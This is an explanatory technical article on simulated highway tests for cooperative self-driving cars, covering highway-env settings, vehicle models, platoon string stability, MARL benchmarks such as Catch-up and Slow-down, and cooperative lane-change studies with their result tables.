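# Simulated highway tests for cooperative self-driving cars: road layouts, random starts, repeated runs and what they show about safety

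## What a simulated highway test is

A simulated highway test is a computer experiment in which researchers put several self-driving cars on a virtual stretch of highway with other traffic and simulate about half a minute of driving. They repeat this many times from different starting positions. Each run is called an episode, and the main result is usually the collision rate, the share of episodes with at least one collision.

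The cars under test are connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which are self-driving cars that exchange data with other cars by radio. The cars around them are called human-driven vehicles (HDVs), although in the simulation a fixed formula takes the place of each driver. Researchers want to judge the cooperative driving controller, the rule or learned policy that chooses acceleration and lane changes for several CAVs so that they act together.

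SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020) names four kinds of cooperation. Cars may share their status (position and speed), share their intent (the path they plan to take), or seek agreement on a plan, such as who merges first. In the fourth kind, called prescriptive, one party, such as a road authority, gives instructions that the others follow. Research on highway controllers usually adds a common goal. A CAV may brake to open a gap for another CAV, and lose time, because the controller takes the whole group's progress into account.

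More cooperation between self-driving cars does not always help. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, cites a 2026 benchmark called MDrive in which sharing sensor data sometimes failed to improve the cars' planning, and negotiation between cars could make driving worse in dense traffic. The benefit therefore needs testing. Hu and colleagues say simulation is needed because testing on real roads is expensive, dangerous and slow to turn up the rare situations that matter most, but they call real-world tests indispensable. A simulator also lets researchers replay identical traffic with two different controllers, which is impossible on a real road.

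Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, add that simulated evaluations are easier to reproduce and scale up, but can miss factors such as network delay, computing time and the fail-safe routines that a real car needs. These omissions would matter less if road tests routinely followed, but Hu and colleagues found that researchers in the field still rely mainly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline protocols for evaluation.

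### One episode, step by step

One example is highway-env, a small open-source simulator that Leurent released in 2018. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after reinforcement learning software, now maintains it. The foundation's *Highway* lists the default settings as four lanes, one controlled car, 50 other cars and a time limit of 40 seconds.

The program first builds a straight road with parallel lanes, no ramps and a speed limit of 30 metres per second (108 km/h). It then adds the controlled car, travelling at 25 m/s, and places the other cars ahead of it with partly random speeds and spacings. The number of lanes is a single setting, so the same program can produce a one-lane or a two-lane test.

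The controller next receives a table, five rows by default, with the position and speed of its own car and a few nearby cars. These numbers come directly from the simulator's memory, so the test leaves out camera detection errors. The controller then picks one of five commands, which the Farama Foundation's *Actions* lists as lane left, idle, lane right, faster and slower. A separate built-in controller adjusts speed and steering to carry out the command. If the command is impossible, such as a move left from the leftmost lane, the program treats it as idle.

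The program then simulates one second of driving. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract* divides that second into 15 equal steps. In each step, the simulated human drivers choose new accelerations, all cars move, and the program checks for collisions. The human drivers can therefore respond 15 times a second, while the controller under test gives one command a second. At 25 m/s, its car travels 25 metres between commands. Researchers can raise the controller's decision rate, which might make it look considerably safer, or just different.

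The collision check treats each car as a rectangle 5 metres long and 2 metres wide. A run ends when the controlled car crashes, or otherwise after 40 decisions (600 physics steps). A car travelling at 25 m/s covers one kilometre in that time. Leaving the road does not end the run by default, but the car receives no reward while it is off the road.

After every decision the program also awards a score, the reward, which a learning controller tries to increase. With the default weights it is

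$$r = \frac{1 - c + 0.1\,\ell + 0.4\,s}{1.5}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the car has crashed and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ runs from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and $s$ runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. A little arithmetic shows why nobody should read this score as a measure of safety. Take a car that drives at 30 m/s in the right-hand lane and crashes in the 35th second. It collects about 34 points. A car that keeps to 20 m/s in the same lane and finishes all 40 seconds unharmed collects about 29. A controller trained on the sum of these rewards has some reason to prefer the first drive, and a paper that reports average reward without the collision rate would make it look like the better one.

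### From one car to a group

By default, an episode tests a single car. The Farama Foundation's *The Multi-Agent setting* explains how to test a group by increasing the number of controlled cars, letting the program accept a command for each car, and having it return a table of observations for each car.

Researchers who want to test cooperation have to build much of the test themselves. In the Farama Foundation's highway code, the reward and the crash that ends a run depend only on the first controlled car, even when there are several. If the second controlled car crashes, the run continues with the wreck on the road, and the reward does not fall unless the first car also runs into trouble. With two controlled cars and 50 others, the program by default places 25 of the others between the two, which leaves them roughly half a kilometre apart with little to cooperate about. The simulator also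 has no model of a radio link. Cars share data only when the researcher's own program passes one car's numbers to another car's controller, and the data arrives instantly and without loss unless the researcher adds delays.

Many of the controllers tested this way come from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually shifts towards those that earn more. MARL trains several agents at once in the same surroundings and rewards good joint behaviour. Hua and colleagues describe the main choices, which are to give all cars the same reward or to give each its own and train for the highest average. Each car's surroundings include other cars that are also learning, so actions that worked earlier may fail once those cars change their behaviour. A common remedy is to train with access to all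 the cars' data and then let each car drive on its own observations. After training, the researchers freeze the policy, the learned rule for choosing actions, and run the test episodes. The test works just as well for a controller that engineers wrote by hand.

### How the simulated car moves

highway-env moves each car by the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, as on a bicycle. It has two inputs, the acceleration $a$ and the angle $\delta$ of the front wheel. The Farama Foundation's *Kinematics* gives the equations, where a dot means the rate of change:

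$$\dot{x} = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi+\beta)$$

$$\dot{v} = a, \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l}\sin\beta, \qquad \beta = \arctan\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\tan\delta\right)$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the car's position, $v$ its speed and $\psi$ its heading. The angle $\beta$ is the difference between the car's heading and the direction its centre is moving. The car moves in the direction $\psi+\beta$ at speed $v$, and its speed changes at exactly the commanded acceleration. It turns faster at higher speeds and when the front wheel is turned further to the side. At each physics step, the program multiplies these rates by one fifteenth of a second and adds the results to the current position, speed and heading.

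The factor of one half is a simplification. *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design* gives the general factor as the distance from the centre of mass to the rear axle divided by the distance between the axles, which equals one half when the centre of mass is midway between them. The length $l$ is that same distance to the rear axle. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* sets it to 2.5 metres, half the car's length, which puts the simulated car's axles at its bumpers.

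These equations leave out mass and tyres, so they allow turns that a real car could not make. Controllers that steer directly may by default turn the front wheel up to 45 degrees. At 25 m/s, this gives the simulated car a sideways acceleration of about 112 m/s², more than eleven times gravity, while ordinary tyres on dry asphalt lose grip at around one times gravity. A real car of this shape would slide at that speed with any wheel angle beyond four or five degrees. The five built-in commands should keep a car well away from such extremes, but the model does not stop a learned policy that steers directly from reaching them.

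The model also leaves out load, so a full car brakes like an empty one and no weight shifts to the front wheels under braking. The brakes act instantly, whereas a real car at 25 m/s would travel 5 metres, one car length in the model, if its brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. That distance matters a great deal in a tight line of cars but hardly at all in loose traffic. Tyre grip matters more once cars change lanes. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) points out that breaking off an overtaking manoeuvre means braking and steering together, which can make a car lose grip at high speed. In highway-env's default physics, the same manoeuvre always succeeds if the geometry allows it, though the simulator offers friction as an option for controllers that steer directly.

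### Many simulators and no standard highway

SUMO is an open-source program that simulates traffic across whole road networks. Flow connects it to reinforcement learning, so that a policy can control some of the cars among simulated human drivers. SMARTS is designed for multi-agent learning among road users with varied behaviour, and *SMARTS* (2020) presents driving as fundamentally a multi-agent problem. MetaDrive generates road maps in endless combinations. Its cars are controlled by raw steering, throttle and brake signals, as MetaDrive's *Action and Policy* explains. CARLA simulates three-dimensional towns and highways, along with cameras and laser scanners. According to Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, its physics includes wheel friction, suspension and the car's centre of mass. This detail takes more computing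 time, which is one reason why researchers who want to run very many episodes tend to choose a lighter simulator.

CARLA and highway-env have the strongest evidence of current use. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA, though they left out multi-agent work, and Hu and colleagues describe cooperative systems from 2025 that were evaluated in it. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) record a new version of highway-env on 7 August 2026. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 release of SUMO, and *COIN* (2026), a MARL method for self-driving cars, cites MetaDrive. The survey still lists SMARTS and Flow as platforms, but the papers it cites for them date from 2020 and 2022.

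None of these tools has produced an agreed highway test with a fixed road, traffic and scoring on which every new controller must be tested. Hu and colleagues list ten suites for closed-loop and scenario evaluation, and researchers usually test highway driving by altering a shared simulator. The maintainers of highway-env encourage this, and Farama Foundation's *Make your own environment* gives the steps. The official package contains two versions of the straight highway. The faster one has three lanes, 20 other cars, a 30-second limit and five physics steps per second, and it ignores collisions between the simulated human drivers. EnvPool offers a third version, implemented separately in another programming language.

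Results can also depend on the simulator's version. In July 2026 the maintainers fixed a bug that had made simulated human drivers crash too often on roads with several connected segments, such as merges and roundabouts. The list of affected roads does not include the straight highway, but collision rates from earlier merging studies may include crashes the bug caused.

Some studies alter the default setup much more. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) also reports results on the highway scenario of highway-env, but the other cars drive towards the controlled ones, the controlled cars start close together and steer directly, and the reward partly depends on keeping formation. Its collision rates therefore can't be meaningfully compared with those from the default setup.

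High scores can mislead even on a single road. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026) note in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* that a controller sometimes reaches a 100 per cent success rate by waiting instead of negotiating for space, which makes traffic as a whole worse. The safest use of these numbers is to compare controllers within one paper, on the same road and under the same traffic. The details still need checking, because in the formation experiment the new method steered the cars directly, while the rival methods designed for discrete choices picked from the five ready-made commands.

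## One lane: keeping distance in a line of cars

In a highway test with one lane, the cars keep their order and do not steer, so each car controls only its acceleration and can run into only the car ahead. Each car's state consists of its speed and its gap, the distance from its front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. The gap changes at a rate equal to the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own speed.

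Researchers call such a line of cars a platoon. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a car's own sensors to keep its distance from the car ahead. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio data from other cars in the line. A crash in a one-lane test is easy to interpret because no lane change or merge can have caused it.

### Whether a disturbance grows

Suppose eight cars drive at 15 m/s and the first briefly slows by 2 m/s. The second car reacts a little late, so it has to slow more. If every car slows 1.2 times as much as the one ahead, their speeds drop by 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5, 4.1, 5.0, 6.0 and 7.2 m/s. The eighth car loses almost half its speed, and in a longer line the thirteenth would have to stop. If each car instead slows 0.8 times as much as the one ahead, the eighth slows by only 0.4 m/s.

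Engineers call a line string stable if disturbances shrink, or at least do not grow, from car to car, and string unstable if they grow. The factor depends on how quickly the speed of the car ahead swings up and down, so the usual requirement is

$$|H(\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every frequency } \omega,$$

where $|H(\omega)|$ is the size of a car's speed swing divided by the size of the swing of the car ahead. On real cars, researchers can read the property off measured curves. *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025) treats the near absence of overshoot in speed and acceleration as its sign.

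The stability of a platoon depends heavily on the time headway, the distance to the car ahead divided by one's own speed. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) found that ordinary ACC in a simulated platoon at 25 m/s became string unstable when the headway fell from 1.2 to 0.9 seconds. Cooperative control tolerates shorter headways, but 0.6 seconds was already below the paper's calculated minimum for it.

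### Catch-up and Slow-down

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) introduced two one-lane tests that MARL researchers still reuse. Eight cars drive for 60 seconds behind a leading vehicle whose speed the program sets. Each car receives a new command every 0.1 seconds and shares its headway, speed and acceleration with cars up to two places away. Speed is limited to 30 m/s, and acceleration and braking to 2.5 m/s².

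"Headway" here is a distance in metres. A collision occurs when it falls below 1 metre, which makes sense only if the distance excludes the length of the car ahead. Jiang, Choi and Sun (2024) state in *Communication-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* that they subtract that length, but some papers do not state whether they do.

At each step $t$, car $i$ incurs the cost

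$$(h_{i,t}-20)^2 + (v_{i,t}-v^*_t)^2 + 0.1\,u_{i,t}^2$$

where $h$ is its headway in metres, $v$ its speed, $v^*$ the target speed and $u$ its acceleration. The target speed is 15 m/s throughout Catch-up and falls to 15 m/s during Slow-down. In training, a car closer than 10 metres also pays $5(10-h)^2$, as a warning before the crash itself.

A collision gives every car a penalty of 1000, but a car driving 3 m/s off the target speed is penalized 9 per step and accumulates the same total in about 11 seconds. How strongly the penalty deters crashes therefore depends on what happens after one. Chu and colleagues make the crashed state absorbing, meaning the simulation cannot leave it. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient MARL for Platoon Stability and Energy-efficiency Co-optimization*, keep the penalty of 1000 but end the training episode at the crash, so the cars also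 avoid all later penalties.

The two scenarios differ in how they start.

In Catch-up, all eight cars begin at 15 m/s, and seven of them already have the right headway. The program places the first car $20a$ metres behind the leading vehicle, with $a$ drawn uniformly at random between 3 and 4, so the gap is 60 to 80 metres. To close the extra 40 to 60 metres within the minute, the first car must average 0.7 to 1 m/s faster than the leader. The others have to follow without bunching up.

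In Slow-down, every headway is 20 metres and all the cars start at the same speed, $15b$ m/s, where $b$ is drawn uniformly between 1.5 and 2.5. Half of the resulting range, 22.5 to 37.5 m/s, exceeds the scenario's limit of 30 m/s, and the paper does not explain what the program does with those speeds. The target speed falls steadily to 15 m/s over 30 seconds, then stays there. At the starting speeds, 20 metres is a time headway of 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, which is very tight. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) sets time headways of 1.0 second behind a connected car and 1.5 seconds behind a human-driven one.

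Slow-down is tight, but the cars can always avoid a crash. The target speed falls by 0.25 to 0.75 m/s each second, less than a third of the braking available. If all the cars braked together at that rate, the gaps between them would not change.

Each scenario varies a single number in its starting state. In Slow-down, the 50 test runs start at different speeds between 22.5 and 37.5 m/s, with some extra variation because the learned policies pick their commands partly at random. A collision rate is a poor summary of such a test. A rate of 26 per cent could mean that the controller fails at every starting speed above 33.6 m/s, or that it fails now and then at all of them. Running the test at evenly spaced starting speeds and plotting the crashes would distinguish these two faults without adding runs.

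### The results, and a limit built into the cars

Chu and colleagues trained six MARL methods and tested each in 50 new episodes. In NeurComm (their own method), CommNet and DIAL, the cars learn what messages to send. IA2C, ConseNet and FPrint don't use learned messages, though FPrint gives each car its neighbours' current policies. No method had a collision in Catch-up, but results were much worse in Slow-down. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

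| Method | Catch-up score | Slow-down score | Slow-down runs with a collision, of 50 | Mean headway in collision-free Slow-down runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPrint | −57.8 | −697.9 | 8 | 18.2 m |
| CommNet | −95.6 | −950.8 | 12 | 16.2 m |
| NeurComm | −94.6 | −934.7 | 13 | 15.8 m |
| DIAL | −246.4 | −1112 | 16 | 14.4 m |
| ConseNet | −419.7 | −1038 | 23 | 11.6 m |
| IA2C | −261.7 | −2209 | 50 | no such runs |

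As with highway-env's reward, a better score does not necessarily mean safer driving. In Slow-down, ConseNet scores better than DIAL despite crashing in seven more runs. The headways also need careful interpretation because they come only from runs without a collision. ConseNet's 27 runs without a collision had an average speed of 8.6 m/s, although the target never drops below 15 m/s. The difference between FPrint's 8 collisions and NeurComm's 13 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

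Chu and colleagues say that avoiding every collision should be the top priority, but that their controllers do not achieve this because safe reinforcement learning was outside the paper's scope. In their plots of the first and last cars of the platoon, the first settled at the target speed and headway, but the disturbance persisted down the line. They suggest two possible causes, delayed information and the simple formula that drives each car.

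Some algebra supports blaming the formula. The learned policy does not choose an acceleration. It chooses two gains, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for the optimal velocity model, a rule that traffic researchers normally use to imitate human drivers:

$$u_i = \alpha\,\big(V(h_i) - v_i\big) + \beta\,(v_{i-1} - v_i)$$

The first term pulls the car towards a speed $V(h)$ that suits its headway, and the second towards the speed of the car ahead. $V$ rises along a cosine curve from 0 at 5 metres to 30 m/s at 35 metres, and passes through exactly 15 m/s at 20 metres. There it climbs by $\pi/2$, or about 1.57 m/s, for each extra metre. For small swings around that point the amplification is

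$$|H(\omega)|^2 = \frac{\beta^2\omega^2 + \alpha^2 k^2}{(\alpha k - \omega^2)^2 + (\alpha+\beta)^2\omega^2}, \qquad k = \frac{\pi}{2}$$

The factor by which a speed swing grows from one car to the next stays at or below 1 at every frequency only if $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha + 2\beta \ge 2k \approx 3.14$. The policy can set each of the gains $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 0.5, so $\alpha + 2\beta$ is at most 1.5. With both gains at 0.5, a speed swing that repeats about every ten seconds grows by a factor of 1.14 per car, and the eighth car's speed swings 2.6 times as much as the first car's.

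Setting $\alpha$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 0.5 damps the swings, but the car then ignores its distance from the car ahead. It loses 2 metres of headway for every 1 m/s the line slows, so a slowdown from 25 to 15 m/s uses up all 20 metres. No fixed choice of gains both holds the distance and damps every swing. A policy that switches between settings might do better, but the limited menu of settings adds more difficulty than the road does. Some of the collisions in the table may therefore be due more to the menu than to MARL.

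### A lane without an end

On a straight road, a disturbance passes down the line of cars and leaves the test with the last one, but on a circular road it returns to the car that started it and can keep growing. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) used a circular road in *Flow* to test whether one automated car can calm the traffic around it. They modelled the road on an experiment in which 22 people driving real cars on a 230-metre circle produced stop-and-go waves without any obstacle, merge or lane change.

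The simulated track also holds 22 cars, one automated and 21 that follow a car-following formula with random noise added to their accelerations. The cars start from standstill, evenly spaced, and for the first 75 seconds the automated car follows the same formula so that waves can form. Again one number, the track length, sets the starting state. Wu and colleagues drew it from between 220 and 270 metres for training, then tested at lengths from 210 to 290 metres, with ten runs for each traffic density.

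The speed of a perfectly smooth flow can be calculated from the spacing between cars. On a 260-metre track, each car has 11.82 metres of road. The car itself takes up 5 metres, and the formula requires a gap of 2 metres plus the distance the car covers in one second. That distance is therefore 4.82 metres, which gives a speed of 4.82 m/s. The learned controllers brought traffic close to this speed, while an older hand-designed controller called FollowerStopper removed the waves but held traffic to 4.15 m/s. The learned controllers also coped with traffic densities outside their training range.

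Traffic on the 230-metre track averaged 3.70 m/s with three automated cars and 4.44 m/s with eleven. Both speeds are higher than the 3.45 m/s that the same calculation gives for smooth human-style driving. The automated cars achieved this by following one another more closely than cars controlled by the formula would.

That gain shows what the ring measures. Wu and colleagues rewarded average speed, with a deduction for harsh acceleration, and their results are speeds, not collision rates. The cars also move at about 17 km/h. The ring is a good test of string stability and a weak one of highway safety, because a controller can do well on it by shrinking the very gaps that protect it. (They also built a two-lane ring, where lane changes come into play.)

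### What later studies have improved

Later studies have used the two platoon scenarios to test newer methods. *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems* (Du, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced DMPO, in which each car learns to predict its surroundings and trains partly on its own predictions. In Catch-up, the first, fifth and eighth cars all settled at 20 metres and 15 m/s, so the back of the line did better than in 2020. Hua and colleagues added energy use to the cost in their 2024 platoon study and trained each method three times from different random seeds. All five methods completed 50 test runs without a collision, so collisions in this test no longer distinguish safer controllers from less safe ones.

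The most useful recent addition is a comparison with plain formulas in *MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *MACRO-LLM* kept the eight cars, the 60 seconds, the targets and both scenarios, but gave the cars a command only every 0.5 seconds, a fifth as often as in 2020. A language model acts for each car and negotiates accelerations with the neighbouring cars. The paper reports how far headways strayed from 20 metres as a root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily.

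In Catch-up, the negotiating cars had an error of 1.24 metres with the language model GPT-4o. The three trained MARL policies had errors of 1.60, 4.77 (DMPO) and 8.69 metres. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula with its settings tuned for the task, had an error of 1.31 metres. It beat every trained policy and came close to the language models, with far less computation than either. The 2020 paper compared learned methods only with one another, so it could not show whether learning was worth the trouble. MARL does not appear to be worth it in this scenario.

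Chen and colleagues also lengthened the platoon to 32 cars, and the headway error fell from 1.24 to 0.73 metres. The drop is largely an effect of averaging. As they point out, only the front of the line starts out of place in Catch-up, so each car added at the back begins with no error and lowers the average. The spread of headways within the line rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.43 metres. The mean error can fall even while a disturbance grows towards the tail, so a study of string stability should report the last car separately. None of their four platoon measures counts collisions.

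*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests how policies handle deliberate disturbances. Its 18 tasks, drawn from traffic, robotics and power grids, include both platoon scenarios. The researchers trained each policy from five random seeds and exposed it to 13 kinds of disturbance, such as noise in the agents' observations or in the commands they carry out. They then started new episodes from the states the disturbances had left the system in, to see whether it recovered.

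Policies that did well without disturbances also did well under mild ones, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Policies that withstood one type of disturbance often failed under another, and those that coped with small errors in all agents did not necessarily cope with a large error in one. The results pool all 18 tasks, so they do not show how badly disturbances would affect a platoon. Still, they give good reason to doubt that a clean record in Catch-up predicts much about how a policy performs when a car has a faulty sensor.

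### What one lane leaves out

In all these tests the cars keep their starting order, but on a highway a car from the next lane can cut in at any moment. Suppose a car 5 metres long moves into the middle of a 20-metre gap at 15 m/s. The headway of the car behind drops at once from 1.33 seconds to half a second, although no car has braked. In Slow-down, the gap can close only as fast as the difference between the two cars' speeds.

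*Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) simulates a harsher version. Four cars cruise at 7 m/s when a new vehicle joins at the front at half that speed and immediately brakes as hard as it can to a standstill. The paper's modified control law, which only the first of the four cars uses, kept the platoon safe. Cars joining or leaving can also cause problems without a crash. Jiang and colleagues note that MARL often gives each car its own policy, so performance can suffer when the line no longer matches the one in training.

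A single-lane test also leaves out the decisions that come before a cut-in. A car stuck behind a slow truck may find the next lane full, and must then choose between waiting and asking another car to make room. Two cooperating cars may head for the same gap, one changing lanes into it while the other speeds up to close it. Either move is safe if the other car holds back, but a controller trained only to keep its distance has not been trained to decide which car should yield.

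## Two lanes: lane changes and competition for gaps

A second lane lets a car overtake, but the car has to fit between a new leader ahead and a new follower behind. It also has to stay clear of its old leader until it has fully left its original lane. If the gap in the other lane is too short, the new follower can slow down to lengthen it.

These extra neighbouring cars can reverse the result of a one-lane test. On the circular road of Wu and colleagues, the learned controllers left much wider gaps between cars than the older hand-designed ones. No car could enter those gaps on a single lane, but Wu and colleagues point out that drivers could change lanes into them on a two-lane road, so the older controllers' tighter spacing would be an advantage there.

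Researchers use the term "cooperative lane change" in two senses. In *FORESEE*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that a car uses radio data to decide when to change lanes. They call the manoeuvre "coordinated" if two or more cars negotiate it and carry it out together. Most other studies also use "cooperative" for this second kind, in which one car makes room for another.

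### One cooperative lane change, step by step

*Lane change maneuver for autonomous vehicles* (Kekatos, Heß and Frehse, 2018) specifies a lane change precisely enough for other researchers to test. Three automated cars (a leader, a middle car and a tail car) drive in the left lane at 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s. They keep 1.5 seconds apart, which puts their rear axles 29.2 metres apart. A fourth car starts in the right lane, level with the leader but at half its speed, and must merge between the middle car and the tail car.

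1. The merging car asks for room. Kekatos and colleagues assume that this has already happened. On a real road it takes a message, and a European standard for such messages is in preparation. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* describes a trial of it in which one car announces that it intends to cut in, and the car behind the gap slows down to let it in.
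2. The cars make room. The merging car stays in its lane and matches the middle car's speed. The tail car drops back until it is 1.5 seconds behind the merging car, as if that car were already in its lane. The middle car moves up if the space is still too short, and the leader speeds up to let it.
3. The merging car checks the gap. It may start to cross only when it is at least one second from both neighbours.
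4. The merging car crosses. Its controller moves the target position 3.5 metres to the left, the width of a lane, and steers towards it.
5. The four cars settle into a line at 70 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart.

The check in step 3 is

$$x_4 < x_2 - (1\,\text{s})\,v_2 \quad \text{and} \quad x_4 > x_1 + (1\,\text{s})\,v_1$$

where $x$ is the position of a car's rear axle, $v$ its speed, and the numbers 1, 2 and 4 stand for the tail car, the middle car and the merging car. At 70 km/h the check requires 38.9 metres between the tail car and the middle car, almost 10 metres more than they start with. The merging car therefore cannot enter until the others have moved. By the end, the distance between the tail car and the middle car has doubled to 58.3 metres.

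This check does not account for the merging car's own speed, which is a weakness. Suppose the merging car passed the check while still at its starting speed of 35 km/h, with the tail car one second behind it at 70 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s², the most the benchmark allows, the tail car would close the gap by 15.8 metres before matching the merging car's speed. Only about 15 metres of clear road would separate them, which is the 19.4 metres between the axles minus a car's length. The merging car would have to accelerate to avoid a collision. Step 2 normally prevents this by matching speeds first, but the check does not.

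Kekatos and colleagues also state formal requirements for the whole manoeuvre. The distance between neighbouring cars must never fall below a threshold, and speed, acceleration and steering must stay within limits. The cars must finish in a line at the desired speed, within a small tolerance. Their car model includes tyre slip, small disturbances and measurement errors of up to 4 centimetres in position, while highway-env's default car has none of these.

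Requirements in this form suit verification software, which calculates every state the cars could reach from a range of starting states and checks whether any of them breaks a rule. A proof of that kind would cover all runs at once, while repeated simulation covers only a sample. Kekatos and colleagues proposed the problem for such software and simulated it from a single starting state, so they showed that the manoeuvre can work but not that it always does. (As printed, their formulas also steer the three cars of the line into the merging car's lane, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should start from the accompanying MATLAB files.)

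### Two ways to simulate the move sideways

In many tests, the policy only issues a lane-change command, such as highway-env's "lane left", and the simulator does the steering. In others, the policy sets the steering angle and acceleration, so it can drift out of its lane or swerve. A collision may then come from a bad decision or from bad steering, and the collision rate does not show which.

An order to change lanes can also take effect at once. This is the default in SUMO, according to *SublaneModel* from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which develops the simulator. One option makes the car cross at a constant sideways speed over a set number of seconds. Another, slower to compute, divides each lane into strips, so that a car can block two lanes while it overtakes.

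Whether a simulated lane change is instant or gradual matters for safety. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, Mu, Zhang and Park give the car an order to move left, move right or keep its lane, and a steering controller takes about 2.4 seconds to carry it out. At 20 m/s the car covers 48 metres in that time and is in both lanes for part of it. An instant lane change rules out any collision that could happen over those 48 metres, but it gives the car behind in the new lane no warning, so it may make other collisions more likely.

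In *CoMoCAVs*, Hu (2025) criticises instant lane changes and designs in which a car cannot turn back once it has started to cross. Hu counts highway-env among the simulators with instant lane changes, but its built-in commands do not work that way. Hu's cars can change course at every step. One neural network picks a lane, and a second network, trained for that lane, sets speed and steering. A complete lane change takes about ten consecutive choices of the same lane. In one run, a car started to change lanes and went back after a single step.

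Hu tested the cars in simulation on a two-lane loop with slow cars scattered over both lanes. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, or about three minutes, and Hu counted collisions among all the cars. The number of collisions depended on the safety threshold, the distance to a slow car ahead at which staying in lane starts to reduce the reward. With the threshold at 2.0, the cars had an average of 6.67 collisions per run over six evaluation seeds. The average fell to 2.67 at 1.0 but rose to 5.5 at 0.5, probably because the shorter distance left the cars too little room for ten matching decisions.

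Hu calls the best setting nearly collision-free. That describes its best run, which had no collisions, better than its average of almost one collision a minute. Hu also chose this setting from four by the same collision count, which makes its result look slightly better than it should. Hu also reports dangerously close passes, especially during overtaking, which a collision count doesn't include, and plans to add a safety layer.

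### Zhou and colleagues' two-lane highway

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted highway-env for a typical two-lane test in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. The road is straight, one-way and 520 metres long. The cars start at random places with speeds of 25 to 30 m/s, so a car that keeps its speed would cover the whole road in 17 to 21 seconds. Training ran for one million steps over 10,000 episodes. At five decisions a second, the average episode of 100 steps lasted 20 seconds, within that range.

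Zhou and colleagues used three traffic levels. The low level has one to three automated cars and as many human-driven ones, the middle level two to four of each, and the high level four to six of each. The human drivers follow a selfish lane-changing rule, which lets them cut in even if the car behind has to brake at 9 m/s², close to emergency braking.

Each automated car picks one of highway-env's five commands and receives the reward

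$$r = 200\,r_s + 4\,r_d + r_v - r_c$$

Here $r_s$ is −1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. The speed term $r_v$ rises from 0 at a minimum speed to 1 at a maximum speed. The comfort term $r_c$ is the sum of −1 for a lane change and −1 for harsh acceleration or braking. The headway term is

$$r_d = \log\frac{d}{v\,t_d}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the car ahead, $v$ the car's own speed and $t_d$ a threshold for the time headway. It is zero at the threshold, negative for a car that follows more closely and positive for one that stays further back.

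The printed formula subtracts $r_c$, which is already negative, so taken literally it rewards the car for changing lanes and braking hard. This is probably a misprint, since Zhou and colleagues found that adding the comfort term made the cars accelerate and brake more smoothly.

The balance between speed and distance is more important. If the maximum speed is 10 m/s above the minimum, as in highway-env's default reward, driving 1 m/s faster adds 0.1 per step through the speed term. At 25 m/s it also subtracts about 0.16 through the headway term, because the same distance gives a shorter headway at a higher speed. A car with traffic ahead therefore scores better by slowing down, and a high score need not mean that it overtakes well.

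Zhou and colleagues encourage cooperation by giving each car the average reward of itself and its close neighbours. A car that slows to let a neighbour in loses some speed reward but shares in any reward the neighbour gains. In their tests, this worked better than averaging over all the cars, and the advantage grew with the number of cars. All cars use the same network, called MA2C, which picks actions and estimates future reward.

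They trained each method with two seeds, which is too few to rule out luck, and compared mean reward per episode. The figures after the ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Low traffic | Middle traffic | High traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA2C (their method) | 58.0 ± 9.3 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.6 ± 8.2 |
| MADQN | 47.5 ± 27.9 | 51.6 ± 32.9 | 48.5 ± 24.1 |
| MAPPO | 32.0 ± 6.6 | 19.3 ± 16.1 | 5.1 ± 19.8 |
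| MAACKTR | 8.8 ± 6.2 | 3.8 ± 10.9 | 4.9 ± 11.0 |

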